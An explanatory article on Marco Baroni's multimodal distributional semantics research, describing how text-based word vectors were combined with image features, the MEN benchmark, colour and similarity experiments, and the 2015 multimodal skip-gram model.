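# Marco Baroni's multimodal distributional semantics: grounding word meaning in images

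## How models learn word meaning from text, and why Baroni held that text is not enough

Distributional semantics, an approach in computational linguistics, represents a word's meaning by the contexts in which the word occurs. Originally, these contexts were other words in a text. Multimodal distributional semantics adds images, so the representation of *banana* draws on pictures of bananas as well as sentences about them. The linguist Marco Baroni worked on such models at the University of Trento in Italy. Between 2011 and 2016, he and his colleagues built several and argued that a model trained on text alone misses part of what words mean, above all what things look like.

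### From word counts to word vectors

Words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. *Car* and *automobile* both occur near *street*, *gas* and *driver*, and a program can exploit this without a dictionary. It goes through a large collection of text, stops wherever a given word occurs, and counts the other words within a fixed distance. For three words and four contexts the result might look like this (with made-up numbers):

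| | street | gas | driver | tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| automobile | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| banana | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Each row is a word vector, the list of numbers that stands for a word in the model. To find out how similar two words are, the program computes the cosine of their vectors, a measure of how closely the two point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

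Here ‖a‖ is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For *car* and *automobile*, the top of the fraction is 800 + 400 + 400 = 1,600 and the lengths are 60 and 30, so the cosine is 1,600 / 1,800, or 0.89. For *car* and *banana* it is 0.09. Because the cosine divides by the lengths, *automobile* doesn't score lower just for being the rarer word.

Real models work the same way on a larger scale. In *Multimodal Distributional Semantics*, Bruni, Tran and Baroni (2014) used about 2.7 billion words of web pages and Wikipedia articles, and counted how often each of 30,000 words appeared near each word in the same set. One version of their text-only model counted the two nearest content words on each side, skipping words like *the*, and another counted the nearest twenty. A narrow window tends to group things of the same kind, such as dogs and cats, while a wide one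 groups words that share a topic, such as *war* and *oil*.

Raw counts favour common words, which occur near everything. The team therefore replaced each count with an association score called local mutual information. For a target word t and a context c, it is

count(t, c) × log [ P(t, c) / (P(t) × P(c)) ]

with negative values set to zero. The fraction compares how often the two words really occur together with how often they would do so by chance.

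To check whether the cosines reflect meaning, researchers compare them with people's judgements. For WordSim353, a widely used test set, 16 people rated 353 pairs of words for similarity on a ten-point scale. *Dollar* and *buck* averaged 9.22, while *professor* and *cucumber* averaged 0.31. Researchers usually score a model by the Spearman correlation between its cosines and the human ratings. They rank the pairs once by rating and once by cosine, then take the difference d between each pair's two ranks. For n pairs without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give a value near 0, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

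### The argument against text alone

The 2014 paper's argument starts from the fact that every number in the *banana* row of the table above relates *banana* to another word. The cognitive scientist Harnad described the problem with such systems in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). If you had to learn Chinese as your first language from only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, each entry would lead to other entries, and you would never find out what any of the words referred to. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols defined only by other symbols can be about the world. Harnad proposed tying the most basic symbols to categories that a system learns to recognise through its senses.

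Harnad wrote about formal symbols in theories of the mind and explicitly did not count neural networks as symbol systems. Bruni and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote, but hold that the same problem arises when a model represents words by their connections to other words.

The psychologists Glenberg and Robertson had already argued against text-only models in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (2000). They wrote 18 short scenarios and gave them to 24 students. In one, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with leaves or, in another version, with water. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who judged sensibility first rated sentences like the leaves version 4.32 on average and those like the water version 1.31. Latent Semantic Analysis, a well-known text-only model, gave the two kinds nearly the same average cosine between sentence and setting,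 .42 and .43. Comparing only the key words also gave similar cosines, .08 for *pillow* and *leaves* and .06 for *pillow* and *water*.

Glenberg and Robertson wrote the sentences to make the cosines match, so their experiment shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Curt Burgess, who had helped develop another of the models they criticized, disputed their argument in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). Bruni and colleagues concede that the specific criticisms may not be entirely well-founded, but they keep the broader complaint that these models, unlike people, have no senses to learn from.

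The next premise is that human knowledge of words draws heavily on perception. Among the evidence Baroni and his colleagues cite is an experiment by Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues (2006), reported in *Memory modulates color appearance*. They showed 14 people photographs of fruit and asked them to adjust the colour until the fruit looked grey. People set the banana slightly blue, because it still looked yellowish to them when the picture had no colour at all. Across seven fruits, they overshot neutral grey by an average of about 8% of the distance between it and the fruit's typical colour. There was no significant shift for plain discs.

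Valenti and Firestone (2019) question whether the banana really looks yellow. In *Finding the "odd one out"*, they had people pick out the object whose colour differed from the others, without naming any colour, and the effect disappeared or even reversed. They suggest that people asked to make a banana grey may simply move its colour well away from yellow to be safe. Either explanation is enough for Baroni's argument, because in both cases people bring knowledge of a banana's colour to the task. A bigger gap is that these people were looking at pictures, while the argument is about words. Bruni and colleagues also cite more closely related brain studies, which found that perceiving the verbs *kick* and *lick* activates areas that control the foot and the tongue.

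Of the 3,594 perceptual features in the McRae norms, Bruni and colleagues count 3,099, or 86%, as visual. The norms are a collection of features that some 725 people listed for 541 objects and animals. The percentage is a good reason to start with vision before sound or smell, but it excludes non-perceptual features, such as *expensive*, so it doesn't measure how common perceptual features are in the norms overall. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) gives a total of only 2,526 features of every kind, so Bruni and colleagues probably counted pairs of a thing and a feature, with yellowness entered separately for each yellow thing.

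The most important caveat, which Bruni and colleagues point out themselves, is that the instructions asked participants to begin with "physical properties, such as internal and external parts" and how the object looks. People who follow that instruction will list many visual features, regardless of how much of their concept of the object is visual. The norms also cover only concrete nouns, which leaves out words like *theory*.

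The remaining premise is that much perceptual knowledge does not get into text, because people rarely write down what they expect every reader to know. A model may therefore learn from text that bananas are tropical and edible but not that they are yellow. Text does contain some perceptual knowledge, since people write about brown dogs more often than pink ones.

An early version of the Trento models provided some evidence for this. *Distributional semantics from text and images* (Bruni, Tran and Baroni, 2011) compared the adjectives closest to each noun in a text-only model and an image-based one. In a random sample of the nouns on which the two differed, the text-only model gave *small* for *ant* and the image-based model gave *black*. For *pistol* the adjectives were *dangerous* and *black*, and for *potato* they were *edible* and *red*. The contrast is not perfectly clean, since the text-only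 model gave *fluffy*, a perceptual adjective, for *squirrel*, and few people would call a potato red.

The argument that vectors made from text are incomplete assumes that people's knowledge of a word includes how the thing looks, and that writers mostly leave this out. Its weakness is that a model might still recover unstated facts from indirect traces in the text, and only a test can settle how often that happens.

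### Three different complaints

Talk of "ungrounded" models runs together three complaints that need different evidence.

One objection to text-only models is that they are psychologically implausible. Children learn the word *dog* while seeing dogs, so a model trained only on text is a poor account of how people learn the word, even if its cosine similarities match human ratings perfectly. Bruni and colleagues call the models' lack of grounding "a serious blow to their psychological plausibility".

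Another claim is that the vectors lack certain information, such as the colour of bananas. This can be tested by measurement. Images might supply what is missing, but different text, or a better way of using the same text, might work just as well.

The more philosophical complaint, about reference, is that the words in the model are not about anything. A model could place the vector for *banana* right next to the vector for *yellow* and still record only relations among words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the missing element as a connection between the system's symbols and "what they pick out in the world", which would give the symbols meaning without a person to interpret them.

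Adding pictures probably does not answer this last complaint. Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, who developed Latent Semantic Analysis, had suggested in 1997 that pictures with and without rabbits could be added as extra columns in the table of counts. Glenberg and Robertson replied that someone would first have to know which pictures contained rabbits. Their reply also applies to the Trento models, which largely follow Landauer and Dumais's suggestion and rely on pictures that people had already labelled. The models' results therefore bear much more on the problem of missing information than on the problem of reference.

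Bruni and colleagues grant that the mismatch between models and people does not by itself prove that the models will do badly at practical tasks. But they think it reasonable to expect perceptual information to improve performance, because a useful model has to capture what people know, and perception informs much of that knowledge.

### The colour experiment of 2012

In *Distributional Semantics in Technicolor*, Bruni, Boleda and colleagues (2012) tested an obvious candidate for the missing information, colour. Two of them listed 52 nouns for things with one typical colour and agreed on the colour of each, choosing from eleven basic colour words (*crow* is black, *fog* grey, *parsley* green). They excluded things with no typical colour (*computer*) and things with several (*zebra*). For each noun, they ranked the eleven colour words by their cosine with the noun and recorded the position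 of the right one. Random ordering would put it sixth on average, and first for about five of the 52 nouns.

The image-based vectors came from 100,000 pictures that players of an online game had labelled. Software grouped similar-looking patches of the pictures into clusters and counted the clusters as if they were words, a technique the 2014 model also uses. One version recorded only colour. Another used SIFT, a standard way of describing local visual patterns that captures parts of objects well, in a variant that also records colour. For the combined models, the team joined each word's text vector and image vector end to end. They also tried a model without image analysis, which represented each word by the list of pictures labelled with it.

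| Model | Correlation with WordSim353 ratings | Median rank of right colour | Right colour first (of 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2-word window | .70 | 5 | 13 |
| Text, 20-word window | .70 | 3 | 11 |
| Images, colour only | .21 | 1 | 27 |
| Images, SIFT | .33 | 3 | 15 |
| Text (20-word) + colour only | .40 | 1 | 27 |
| Text (20-word) + SIFT | .64 | 2 | 17 |
| Picture labels | .52 | 1 | 37 |

Two other text-only models did no better, with 7 and 9 nouns right. In a 2015 talk, *Grounding word representations in the visual world*, Baroni listed some of the text-only models' mistakes: the sky is green, violins are blue, coffee is green, crows are white and flour is black. The last two mistakes probably arose because *black* and *white* occur in much the same contexts. Their vectors therefore lie close together, and small chance differences in the counts determine which is nearer to *crow*.

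Images with colour information clearly beat text here. Bruni and colleagues write that every model with visual information reached a median rank of 1, but in their table the SIFT model has a median of 3 and gets only two more nouns right than the best text-only model. It labelled pigs brown, perhaps because it picked up the mud around them. Adding text to the colour-only vectors left the score at 27.

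The best result complicates the case that text is not enough, because the picture-label model got 37 nouns right without analysing any pixels. People who describe pictures do write down colours, which fits the premise that ordinary writers leave them out. But it also means that words can convey colour well if they come from the right situation. According to a footnote, the team first tried counting how often colour adjectives and nouns occur directly together. The results were promising, but the team dropped the method because it cannot generalise to pairs that never co-occur in the data. So some of the text-only failure probably comes from the way these vectors use text.

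Text was far better than images for measuring general word similarity. On WordSim353, no combination of the two beat the best text-only models. On a second set of word pairs that the team had drawn from picture labels, the best combined model, after tuning on other pairs from the same set, scored .69, compared with .66 for text alone.

Models that combine text and images did better on a harder test. The team took 342 phrases made of a colour word and a noun, 227 of them literal (*white towel*, *black feather*) and 115 nonliteral (*white wine*, *green future*). A good model should put the noun closer to the colour word in the literal phrases. The average difference in normalised cosine between the two groups was .53 for the best text-only model, .57 for the model using SIFT image features and .73 for the two combined. Image models that used only colour scored between .24 and .28, and the picture-label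 model scored .29. The cosines of the best text-only and image-based models were practically uncorrelated across the phrases, as one would expect if each contributes different information.

Text-based and image-based models both separated literal from non-literal uses of *black* and *green*, whose non-literal uses have their own topics (race and ecology, respectively). Only image-based models separated them for *blue* and *red*, whose non-literal uses, in phrases like *blue note* and *red district*, share no such topic. Neither kind of model separated them for *white*, possibly because its non-literal uses vary so much, from white wine to white smiles.

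## The 2014 model: counting patches of images as if they were words

Colour is only part of what pictures show, and a test on colour words favours images. In their 2014 paper, Bruni and colleagues asked whether pictures improve word vectors in general. To find out, they had to turn pictures into counts that resemble word counts, then combine the image and text information, a step called fusion.

### Earlier multimodal models

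In *Visual Information in Semantic Representation*, Feng and Lapata (2010) built the first model of this kind from 3,361 BBC News articles, each with a picture. They counted clusters of picture patches as extra words, as Baroni's team later did in the colour experiment. They trained a topic model, which represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. A word's vector lists its probability under each topic.

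On pairs from WordSim353, this model's similarities had a correlation of .32 with human ratings, compared with .25 for a topic model without pictures. (These are Pearson correlations, which compare scores instead of ranks.) For example, the pictures helped connect *apple* with *red*, the most common answer when psychologists asked people for the first word that *apple* brought to mind. The two words never occur together in the articles, but pictures with apples resemble pictures with other red things. The design's drawback was that words and pictures had to come from the same documents, which left only about 540,000 words of text.

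Leong and Mihalcea (2011) avoided this restriction in *Going Beyond Text*. They computed one similarity score from text and another from ImageNet, a database of pictures that people had checked and sorted by noun, and combined the two. Their best result on WordSim353 was .59, using pictures and Latent Semantic Analysis together, compared with .52 for Latent Semantic Analysis alone. But they could use only 56 of the 353 pairs because ImageNet lacked many of the words.

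In their 2011 model, Bruni and colleagues joined each word's text vector and image vector end to end. They also checked whether adding the same number of extra text features would have helped as much. Adding images gave the higher score on WordSim353 at every vector size, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded only that adding images is "at least not damaging".

### Turning pictures into counts

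For text, the 2014 model uses the weighted word counts described earlier, with either the narrow window (2 words) or the wide one (20 words). About 20,500 words have both a text vector and an image vector.

The pictures came from the ESP Game, the online labelling game also used for the colour experiment. Two players independently try to think of the same word for a picture. Once enough pairs of players have agreed on a word, it becomes a label, and later players have to find a different one. The 100,000 pictures average 14 labels each. Many are logos or cluttered scenes, and ImageNet's pictures are much cleaner. But ImageNet's labels were all nouns, and in 2013 they covered only about half the word pairs in WordSim353. Players of the ESP Game also used adjectives, verbs and words like *vacation*. Bruni and colleagues add that people don't learn the word *mountain* from carefully annotated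 pictures of mountains with little else in them.

Pictures, unlike texts, don't come divided into words, so the software lays a grid of points five pixels apart over each picture and describes patches of four sizes around each point. It uses SIFT, the technique from the colour experiment, which divides each patch into a 4 × 4 array of squares and records how strongly the picture changes in each of eight directions within each square. This makes 128 numbers per patch. The team did this separately for hue, saturation and brightness and averaged the results.

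A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorts the patches from all the pictures into 5,000 groups, assigning each patch to the group with the nearest centre. Each group is a visual word. It may correspond to something with a name, such as an eye or a wheel, or just to a kind of edge or texture. The team tried between 500 and 5,000 visual words, and 5,000 worked best, so a larger number might have done better.

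After that, the program counts visual words in the same way as ordinary ones. The paper's example has three pictures with the label *monkey* and, for simplicity, only four visual words:

| | Visual word 1 | Visual word 2 | Visual word 3 | Visual word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Second picture | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Third picture | 2 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| *monkey* (sum) | 2 | 18 | 12 | 7 |

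The bottom row is the raw image vector for *monkey*. Local mutual information then reduces the weight of visual words that appear in pictures of all kinds of things. The real model also divides each picture into 16 regions and counts the visual words in each one separately, so a patch in the top left corner is treated as different from the same patch in the bottom right. With 5,000 visual words and 16 regions, an image vector has 80,000 numbers.

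The method combines all the pictures with a given label, so the vector for *bank* mixes rivers with buildings. It also counts the whole picture, including the background. In a pilot study with 20 words, the team separated the objects from their surroundings and found that the surroundings predicted relatedness between words better than the objects did. Pictures of deer and wolves, for example, show similar landscapes. The image vectors therefore partly record where things are found rather than what they look like, which is useful for judging relatedness.

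### Fusion

The model can combine text and images at two stages. In the optional first stage, called mixing, the two kinds of information affect each other. The team put each word's 30,000 text scores and 80,000 image scores side by side in one row of a large table, M. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites the table as a product:

M = UΣVᵗ

U describes patterns across the words, V describes the matching patterns across the features, and Σ holds a number for the strength of each pattern. Keeping only the k strongest gives an approximation of the original table:

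Mₖ = UₖΣₖVₖᵗ

This table has the same number of rows and columns as M, so the program can split it back into a text part and an image part. But the values in each part now reflect patterns from both the text and the images.

Bruni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the words *pizza* and *coin*, which rarely share a context in text, although both things are round. Suppose that *plate* occurs near *pizza*, that *medal* occurs near *coin*, and that pictures of plates and medals share a visual word for a round edge. With made-up numbers and k = 1, mixing has this effect:

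| | Near *pizza* (text) | Near *coin* (text) | Round edge (image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *plate* before | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *medal* before | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *plate* after | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *medal* after | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The cosine between the two text parts rises from 0 to 1, even though the texts have not changed. Real models keep hundreds of patterns, so the effect is much weaker.

In the second stage, the program calculates how similar two words are. Feature-level fusion joins the text vector Fₜ and the image vector Fᵥ end to end (the symbol ⊕ means joining), with a weight α for text:

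F = α × Fₜ ⊕ (1 − α) × Fᵥ

It then takes the cosine of the joined vectors. Scoring-level fusion first computes a text cosine Sₜ and an image cosine Sᵥ, and then averages them with a weight β:

S = β × Sₜ + (1 − β) × Sᵥ

If two words have a text cosine of 0.2 and an image cosine of 0.6, equal weights give 0.4.

These methods are more alike than they look. If all the text and image vectors have length 1, feature-level fusion gives a cosine of [α²Sₜ + (1 − α)²Sᵥ] / [α² + (1 − α)²], which is also a weighted average of the two cosines. The methods differ more when the lengths vary, as they do after mixing. Even without mixing, they gave slightly different results in the paper, so the team presumably scaled its vectors or scores in some other way.

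To choose the settings, the team tried nine values of k, from 16 to 4,096, and eleven weights from 0 to 1 for each method, or 9 × (11 + 11) = 198 combinations. Some of these combinations gave images no weight. For word relatedness, the search selected feature-level fusion with equal weights for text and images, and a k of 512 for the narrow window or 1,024 for the wide one.

### The MEN benchmark

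A search like this needs some word pairs for tuning and others for testing, and WordSim353 is too small to split. Bruni and colleagues therefore built MEN, named after its creators, Marco, Elia and Nam. It has 3,000 pairs, 2,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) still uses it to evaluate language models.

Every word in MEN occurs at least 700 times in the text collection and at least 50 times as a picture label. Since most random pairs of words are unrelated, the team ranked all possible pairs by their cosine in the wide-window text-only model. They took the top 1,000 pairs, another 1,000 from the next 2,000, and a final 1,000 from the rest.

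Online workers then saw two pairs at a time and chose the more related one. The instructions explained that *wheels* and *car* are more related than *dog* and *race*, because every car has wheels but not every dog races. Workers compared each pair with 50 random others, and its score is the share of these comparisons in which they chose it. They chose *fun* and *night* in 20 of 50, for a score of 0.4. *Beach* and *sand* scored 0.96, and *bakery* and *zebra* scored 0. MEN measures relatedness in a broad sense, so *flower* and *petal* (0.92) score nearly as high as *cathedral* and *church* (0.94).

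Because different workers compared each pair with different other pairs, their agreement could not be measured in the usual way. Bruni and Baroni therefore rated all 3,000 pairs themselves on a seven-point scale. Their ratings correlated with each other at .68 (Spearman), and the average of the two correlated with the MEN scores at .84. They treat .84 as an upper bound on what a model can realistically achieve.

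### Results

The table gives Spearman correlations for the 1,000 MEN test pairs and for the 252 WordSim353 pairs that the models cover. The last column gives purity on a different task, sorting 231 nouns into 21 categories such as vehicles and trees. Purity is the share of nouns that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the narrow text window and the second for the wide one.

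| Model | MEN | WordSim353 | Noun categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | .73 / .68 | .70 / .70 | .73 / .65 |
| Images only | .43 | .36 | .26 |
| Joined end to end, no mixing | .75 / .73 | .67 / .67 | .74 / .64 |
| Text part after mixing | .77 / .74 | .73 / .75 | .74 / .67 |
| Image part after mixing | .55 / .57 | .52 / .51 | .35 / .29 |
| Best feature-level fusion | .78 / .76 | .72 / .75 | .74 / .69 |
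| Best scoring-level fusion | .78 / .77 | .71 / .72 | .75 / .69 |

The best feature-level model significantly outperforms text alone on both sets of word pairs. As in the colour experiment, simply joining the vectors lowers the score on WordSim353, here to .67, but mixing raises it above the text-only score.

The team also retrained Feng and Lapata's kind of model on the ESP Game pictures, and it scored only .30 on MEN. This was a harsh test because the picture labels were the model's only text. The best 2014 models reached Pearson correlations of .46 to .49 on the WordSim353 pairs that Feng and Lapata had used, well above the original model's .32, even though the 2014 models lacked vectors for 71 of the 253 pairs, which counted as 0.

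Images helped with concrete words and hardly at all with abstract ones, as expected if they supply perceptual information. A program had rated each word's concreteness from text, with *donut* at the concrete end and *improbable* near the abstract end. For the 837 test pairs of two concrete words, adding images to the wide-window model raised the correlation from .70 to .78. For the 163 pairs with at least one abstract word, the correlation rose from .51 to .52. The highly related pairs that gained most included *candy* and *chocolate*, *bicycle* and *bike*, and *cheetah* and *lion*. Text alone did better on *dawn* and *dusk* and on *grape* and *wine*.

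The separate text and image vectors also favour different kinds of adjectives. Bruni and colleagues repeated their 2011 comparison of closest adjectives with the new vectors and 184 concrete nouns. The wide-window text model and the image model agreed on only 20% of the nouns. These are some of their disagreements:

| Noun | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | ripe | red |
| carrot | fresh | orange |
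| gorilla | wild | black |
| stove | electric | hot |
| sofa | comfortable | old |
| elephant | wild | white |

In a random sample of 20 disagreements, the image model gave a colour 11 times (the paper's count is 12, but its list has 11). The text model gave one only once, *white* for *hat*. Some of the image model's answers were poor, such as *white* for *elephant*. It also gave *old* for four of the nouns, including *trout*.

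The noun-category results are weaker evidence. Even the largest gain for the feature-level model, from .65 to .69 with the wide window, was not significant. Some errors had little to do with vision. For example, the model put *branch* with the trees, while the test classifies it as a social unit.

### How much of the gain comes from images

The multimodal vectors might do better simply because they contain more numbers. To test this, Bruni and colleagues expanded the text-only vectors from 30,000 context words to 110,000, the same size as the multimodal ones. The score on MEN with the wide window rose only from .68 to .69. The score for noun categories rose from .65 to .66 with the wide window and fell from .73 to .69 with the narrow one. For scoring-level fusion, they used regression and found that image cosines explained more of the variation in human ratings than an extra variable would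 by chance.

The control rules out sheer size, but the best multimodal models also went through SVD, and the text-only model did not. SVD can improve word vectors even without images, by smoothing out noise. Some evidence suggests that this was not the main cause of the gain. Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict! A systematic comparison of context-counting vs. context-predicting semantic vectors*, tested 36 text-only counting models on the same MEN test pairs. Some used SVD, and none scored above .72. But those models used windows of 2 and 5 words, so the question remains open for the wide window, where the gain was largest.

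The same study casts more doubt on Bruni and colleagues' conclusion, from the test with 110,000 features, that they had "pretty much exhausted the useful textual information", at least for their corpus and window-based method. Baroni and colleagues also tested models that learn vectors by predicting a word from its neighbours instead of counting. Trained on a similar amount of text and no pictures, the best of these scored .80 on MEN, above the .78 of the best multimodal model. Even with settings chosen on a different set of word pairs, these models reached .79. So the text still contained useful information that counting had missed, and improving the text method helped more than adding these image vectors.

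Bruni and colleagues admit that the improvement from images is "not dramatic", and mention the pessimistic reading that language already encodes enough perceptual information. They answer that the gain is reliable, that their tests include many words for which vision matters little, and that a score of .78 leaves little room below the ceiling of .84. But .84 was not a true ceiling, since ACL's list of published scores, *MEN Test Collection (State of the art)*, includes several above .86. One is from the system in *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016), which combines word vectors with a graph of general knowledge instead of pictures. The .84 figure came from only two people's ratings, and a good model can match the crowd's average better than two people do.

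Most of the benefit also remains if the model discards its image features after mixing. The text part alone then scores .77 on MEN with the narrow window, compared with .78 for the full model, and its similarity scores correlate at .98 with the full model's. Pictures thus helped mainly by changing the text features, as in the example of *plate* and *medal*.

In *Learning Image Embeddings using Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Multi-Modal Semantics*, Kiela and Bottou (2014) replaced visual words with features from a neural network trained to recognise objects. They joined these features to text vectors learned by prediction, and report a clear gain over visual words.

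## The 2015 model: learning to predict words and images together

Kiela and Bottou still made their text and image vectors separately. In 2015, Angeliki Lazaridou, Nghia The Pham and Marco Baroni published the multimodal skip-gram model, which learns from text and images together. They objected that earlier models learned from the two separately, while people often hear a word and see the thing at the same time. Those models also needed pictures for every word, and most words in a large vocabulary have none. Pictures affected only the vectors of the words that labelled them, so thousands of pictures of leopards and tigers would add nothing to the vector for *jaguar*.

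### Predicting a word's neighbours

The 2015 model extends skip-gram, a method Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Skip-gram learns vectors by prediction instead of counting. Every word starts with a random vector (300 numbers in the Trento version), and the program goes through a text word by word. In *the tired gentleman sat on the sofa*, it uses the vector for *gentleman* to predict *tired*, *sat* and other nearby words, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors because they need to predict similar words.

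The probability of finding a word c near the word w is

p(c | w) = exp(n(c) · u(w)) / Σₓ exp(n(x) · u(w))

Each word has two vectors, u and n. The program uses u to make predictions from the word and n to predict the word as a neighbour of another. Only u serves as the word vector afterwards. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the sum at the bottom covers the whole vocabulary. If there were only three words, with dot products of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be .67, .24 and .09. Training raises the log probabilities of the neighbours that actually occur, and L_text(w) is the sum of these log probabilities for one position in the text.

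### Adding the images

For words with pictures, the program also compares the word's vector with image vectors. It maximises the average, over all positions in the text, of

L_text(w) + L_image(w)

L_image(w) = −Σₓ max(0, γ − cos(u(w), v(w)) + cos(u(w), v(x)))

Here v(w) is the image vector for w, each x is another word drawn at random, and γ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the cosine between *cat* and the cat pictures is 0.6, and the cosine between *cat* and some truck pictures is 0.3. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2, so training moves the vector for *cat* towards the cat pictures and away from the truck pictures. If the first cosine were 0.8, the loss would be zero and this pair would not change the vector further. The word vector therefore doesn't have to copy the image vector, so it can also reflect what the model learns from text.

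L_image is zero for words without pictures, but the images still affect their vectors indirectly. Suppose the model has pictures of leopards but none of jaguars. The image term moves the vector for *leopard*, and the neighbour vectors of words like *prey* shift so that *leopard* still predicts them. *Jaguar* occurs near many of the same words, so its vector also moves, roughly toward the leopard pictures.

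The model has two versions. Version A compares word vectors and image vectors directly, as in the formula above, so both must have the same number of entries. Version B replaces the word vector u(w) in the image term with M × u(w), where M is a matrix learned during the same training. M is a cross-modal mapping, a function that takes a vector from word space to image space, so the word vectors themselves no longer have to resemble image vectors.

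The team trained the model on 800 million words of Wikipedia text. They also took 100 ImageNet pictures for each of 5,100 words and passed them through a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled pictures to detect edges, textures and eventually whole objects. Each word's image vector combines the network's features for its 100 pictures.

### Similarity between words

The team tested the vectors on MEN, the relatedness benchmark from 2014, and on three other sets of human ratings. SimLex-999 measures similarity and excludes mere association. As Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Language with vision*, point out, *clothes* and *closet* score only 1.96 out of 10 there, compared with 8.00 in WordSim353. SemSim and VisSim contain pairs of concrete nouns, which people rated for similarity in meaning and in appearance respectively. The scores are Spearman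 correlations:

| Vectors | MEN | SimLex-999 | SemSim | VisSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (skip-gram) | .70 | .33 | .62 | .48 |
| Text and images joined, then SVD | .61 | .28 | .65 | .58 |
| Version A | .75 | .37 | .72 | .63 |
| Version B | .74 | .40 | .66 | .60 |

Both versions beat text alone on every set. The largest gain was .15, for version A on visual similarity, as one would expect if text leaves out how things look. The second row comes from Baroni's 2015 talk. Simply combining the two kinds of vector did worse than text alone on MEN and SimLex-999, probably because many of the words had no pictures.

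The results differ for pairs in which both words have images. On those pairs, the 2014 vectors still led on MEN, with .77, but image features alone led on SimLex-999, with .54. The 2014 vectors were built from more than three times as much text as the 2015 model, so their lead on MEN doesn't show that the older method was better.

Adding images changed the nearest neighbours of individual words. For *donut*, text alone gave *fridge*, *diner* and *candy*, while version A gave *pizza*, *sushi* and *sandwich*. For *owl*, version A replaced *pheasant* and *squirrel* with *eagle* and *falcon*. Neighbours also changed for words without pictures of their own, such as *tobacco*, which moved closer to *cigarette* and *cigar* and away from *coffee*.

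Later work found larger gains from spreading visual information in this way. Shahmohammadi and colleagues took existing text vectors and learned a linear mapping that helped predict pictures from whole captions. They used about 118,000 pictures and the 10,000 most frequent caption words, then applied the mapping to two million words. With one set of text vectors, the correlation rose from .408 to .526 on SimLex-999 and from .805 to .851 on MEN. It also rose for the most abstract quarter of SimLex-999, from .433 to .546. However, some of the improvement may come from the text of the captions rather than the pictures.

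### Finding pictures for words without pictures

Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni used a zero-shot test to check more directly whether visual information reaches words that had no images in training. They set aside a quarter of the 5,100 words with pictures and retrained the models without those words' pictures. They also excluded test words that the image network had already learned to recognise. The labelling task was to find the right word for an image vector, and the retrieval task was to find the right image vector for a word. Both searches covered all 5,100 candidates.

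The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right answer was among the first 1, 10 or 50:

| Task and vectors | First 1 | First 10 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, text only | 1.5 | 14.2 | 36.1 |
| Labelling, version A | 2.1 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| Labelling, version B | 2.2 | 20.2 | 43.5 |
| Retrieval, text only | 1.9 | 11.5 | 30.4 |
| Retrieval, version A | 1.9 | 13.9 | 33.6 |
| Retrieval, version B | 1.9 | 13.2 | 38.3 |

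These numbers are too low for practical use, though guessing would put the right answer in the first ten only 0.2% of the time. The difference between 1.5% and 2.2% in labelling amounts to at most nine words. In retrieval, there was no difference for the top answer. The multimodal vectors were better at finding the right group of concepts, such as big cats, than the exact one, such as jaguar.

The text-only vectors needed a mapping between them and the image vectors, which the team learned by regression. For labelling, the team trained this mapping on more word–image pairs than the multimodal models' mappings. In retrieval, version A needed no extra mapping, since the program could look for the image vector nearest to the word vector. Version A still did about as well as the text-only vectors or better, which is good evidence that visual information had spread to the test words. But the text-only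 scores were also far above chance, so vectors made without any pictures already contained much of the structure needed to predict what something looks like.

### Abstract words

Images had seemed to help little with abstract words, and sometimes to do harm. In *Improving Multi-Modal Representations Using Image Dispersion*, Kiela, Hill and colleagues (2014) therefore measured image dispersion, which is how much the pictures for a word differ from each other. They took 50 Google Images results for each word and averaged the distances between all pairs of pictures. Pictures for *elephant* look much alike, while those for *happiness* vary widely. Across 200 words, dispersion correlated with abstractness at .61. A model that used pictures only for words with low dispersion did better than one that used them for every word.

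Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni tried a different approach, which psychologists call indirect grounding. An abstract word like *freedom* names something that nobody can photograph, but it might acquire a connection to perception through the concrete words that occur near it. Steve Howell and colleagues had compared this in 2005 to explaining *love* to a child by describing scenes that go with it. They thought such a word inherits some meaning from the concrete ones but is never fully grounded.

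To test the idea, the team used 198 of the 200 words for which Kiela and colleagues had reported that correlation. For each word, they found the picture nearest to its version A vector and paired it with a random picture. They excluded any picture labelled with the word. At least 20 online workers per word then chose which of the two pictures seemed more closely related to the word.

For 73% of the 99 more concrete words, significantly more people chose the model's picture than chance would predict. For the 99 more abstract words, the figure was 23%. Random pictures would give a figure close to zero, because these percentages count only words with a statistically significant preference. The successes included *freedom*, *god*, *theory* and *together*, and the failures included *place* and *wrong*. Slides from Baroni's talk pair *theory* with a bookcase, *reality* with a television and, less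 convincingly, *idea* with socks.

Only two of the abstract words, *memory* (a memory board) and *stop* (a stop sign), had pictures in training. Excluding these two words, the share was still 23%. Among the 30 concrete words without training pictures, it was 53%, so part of the gap between concrete and abstract words came from the training pictures.

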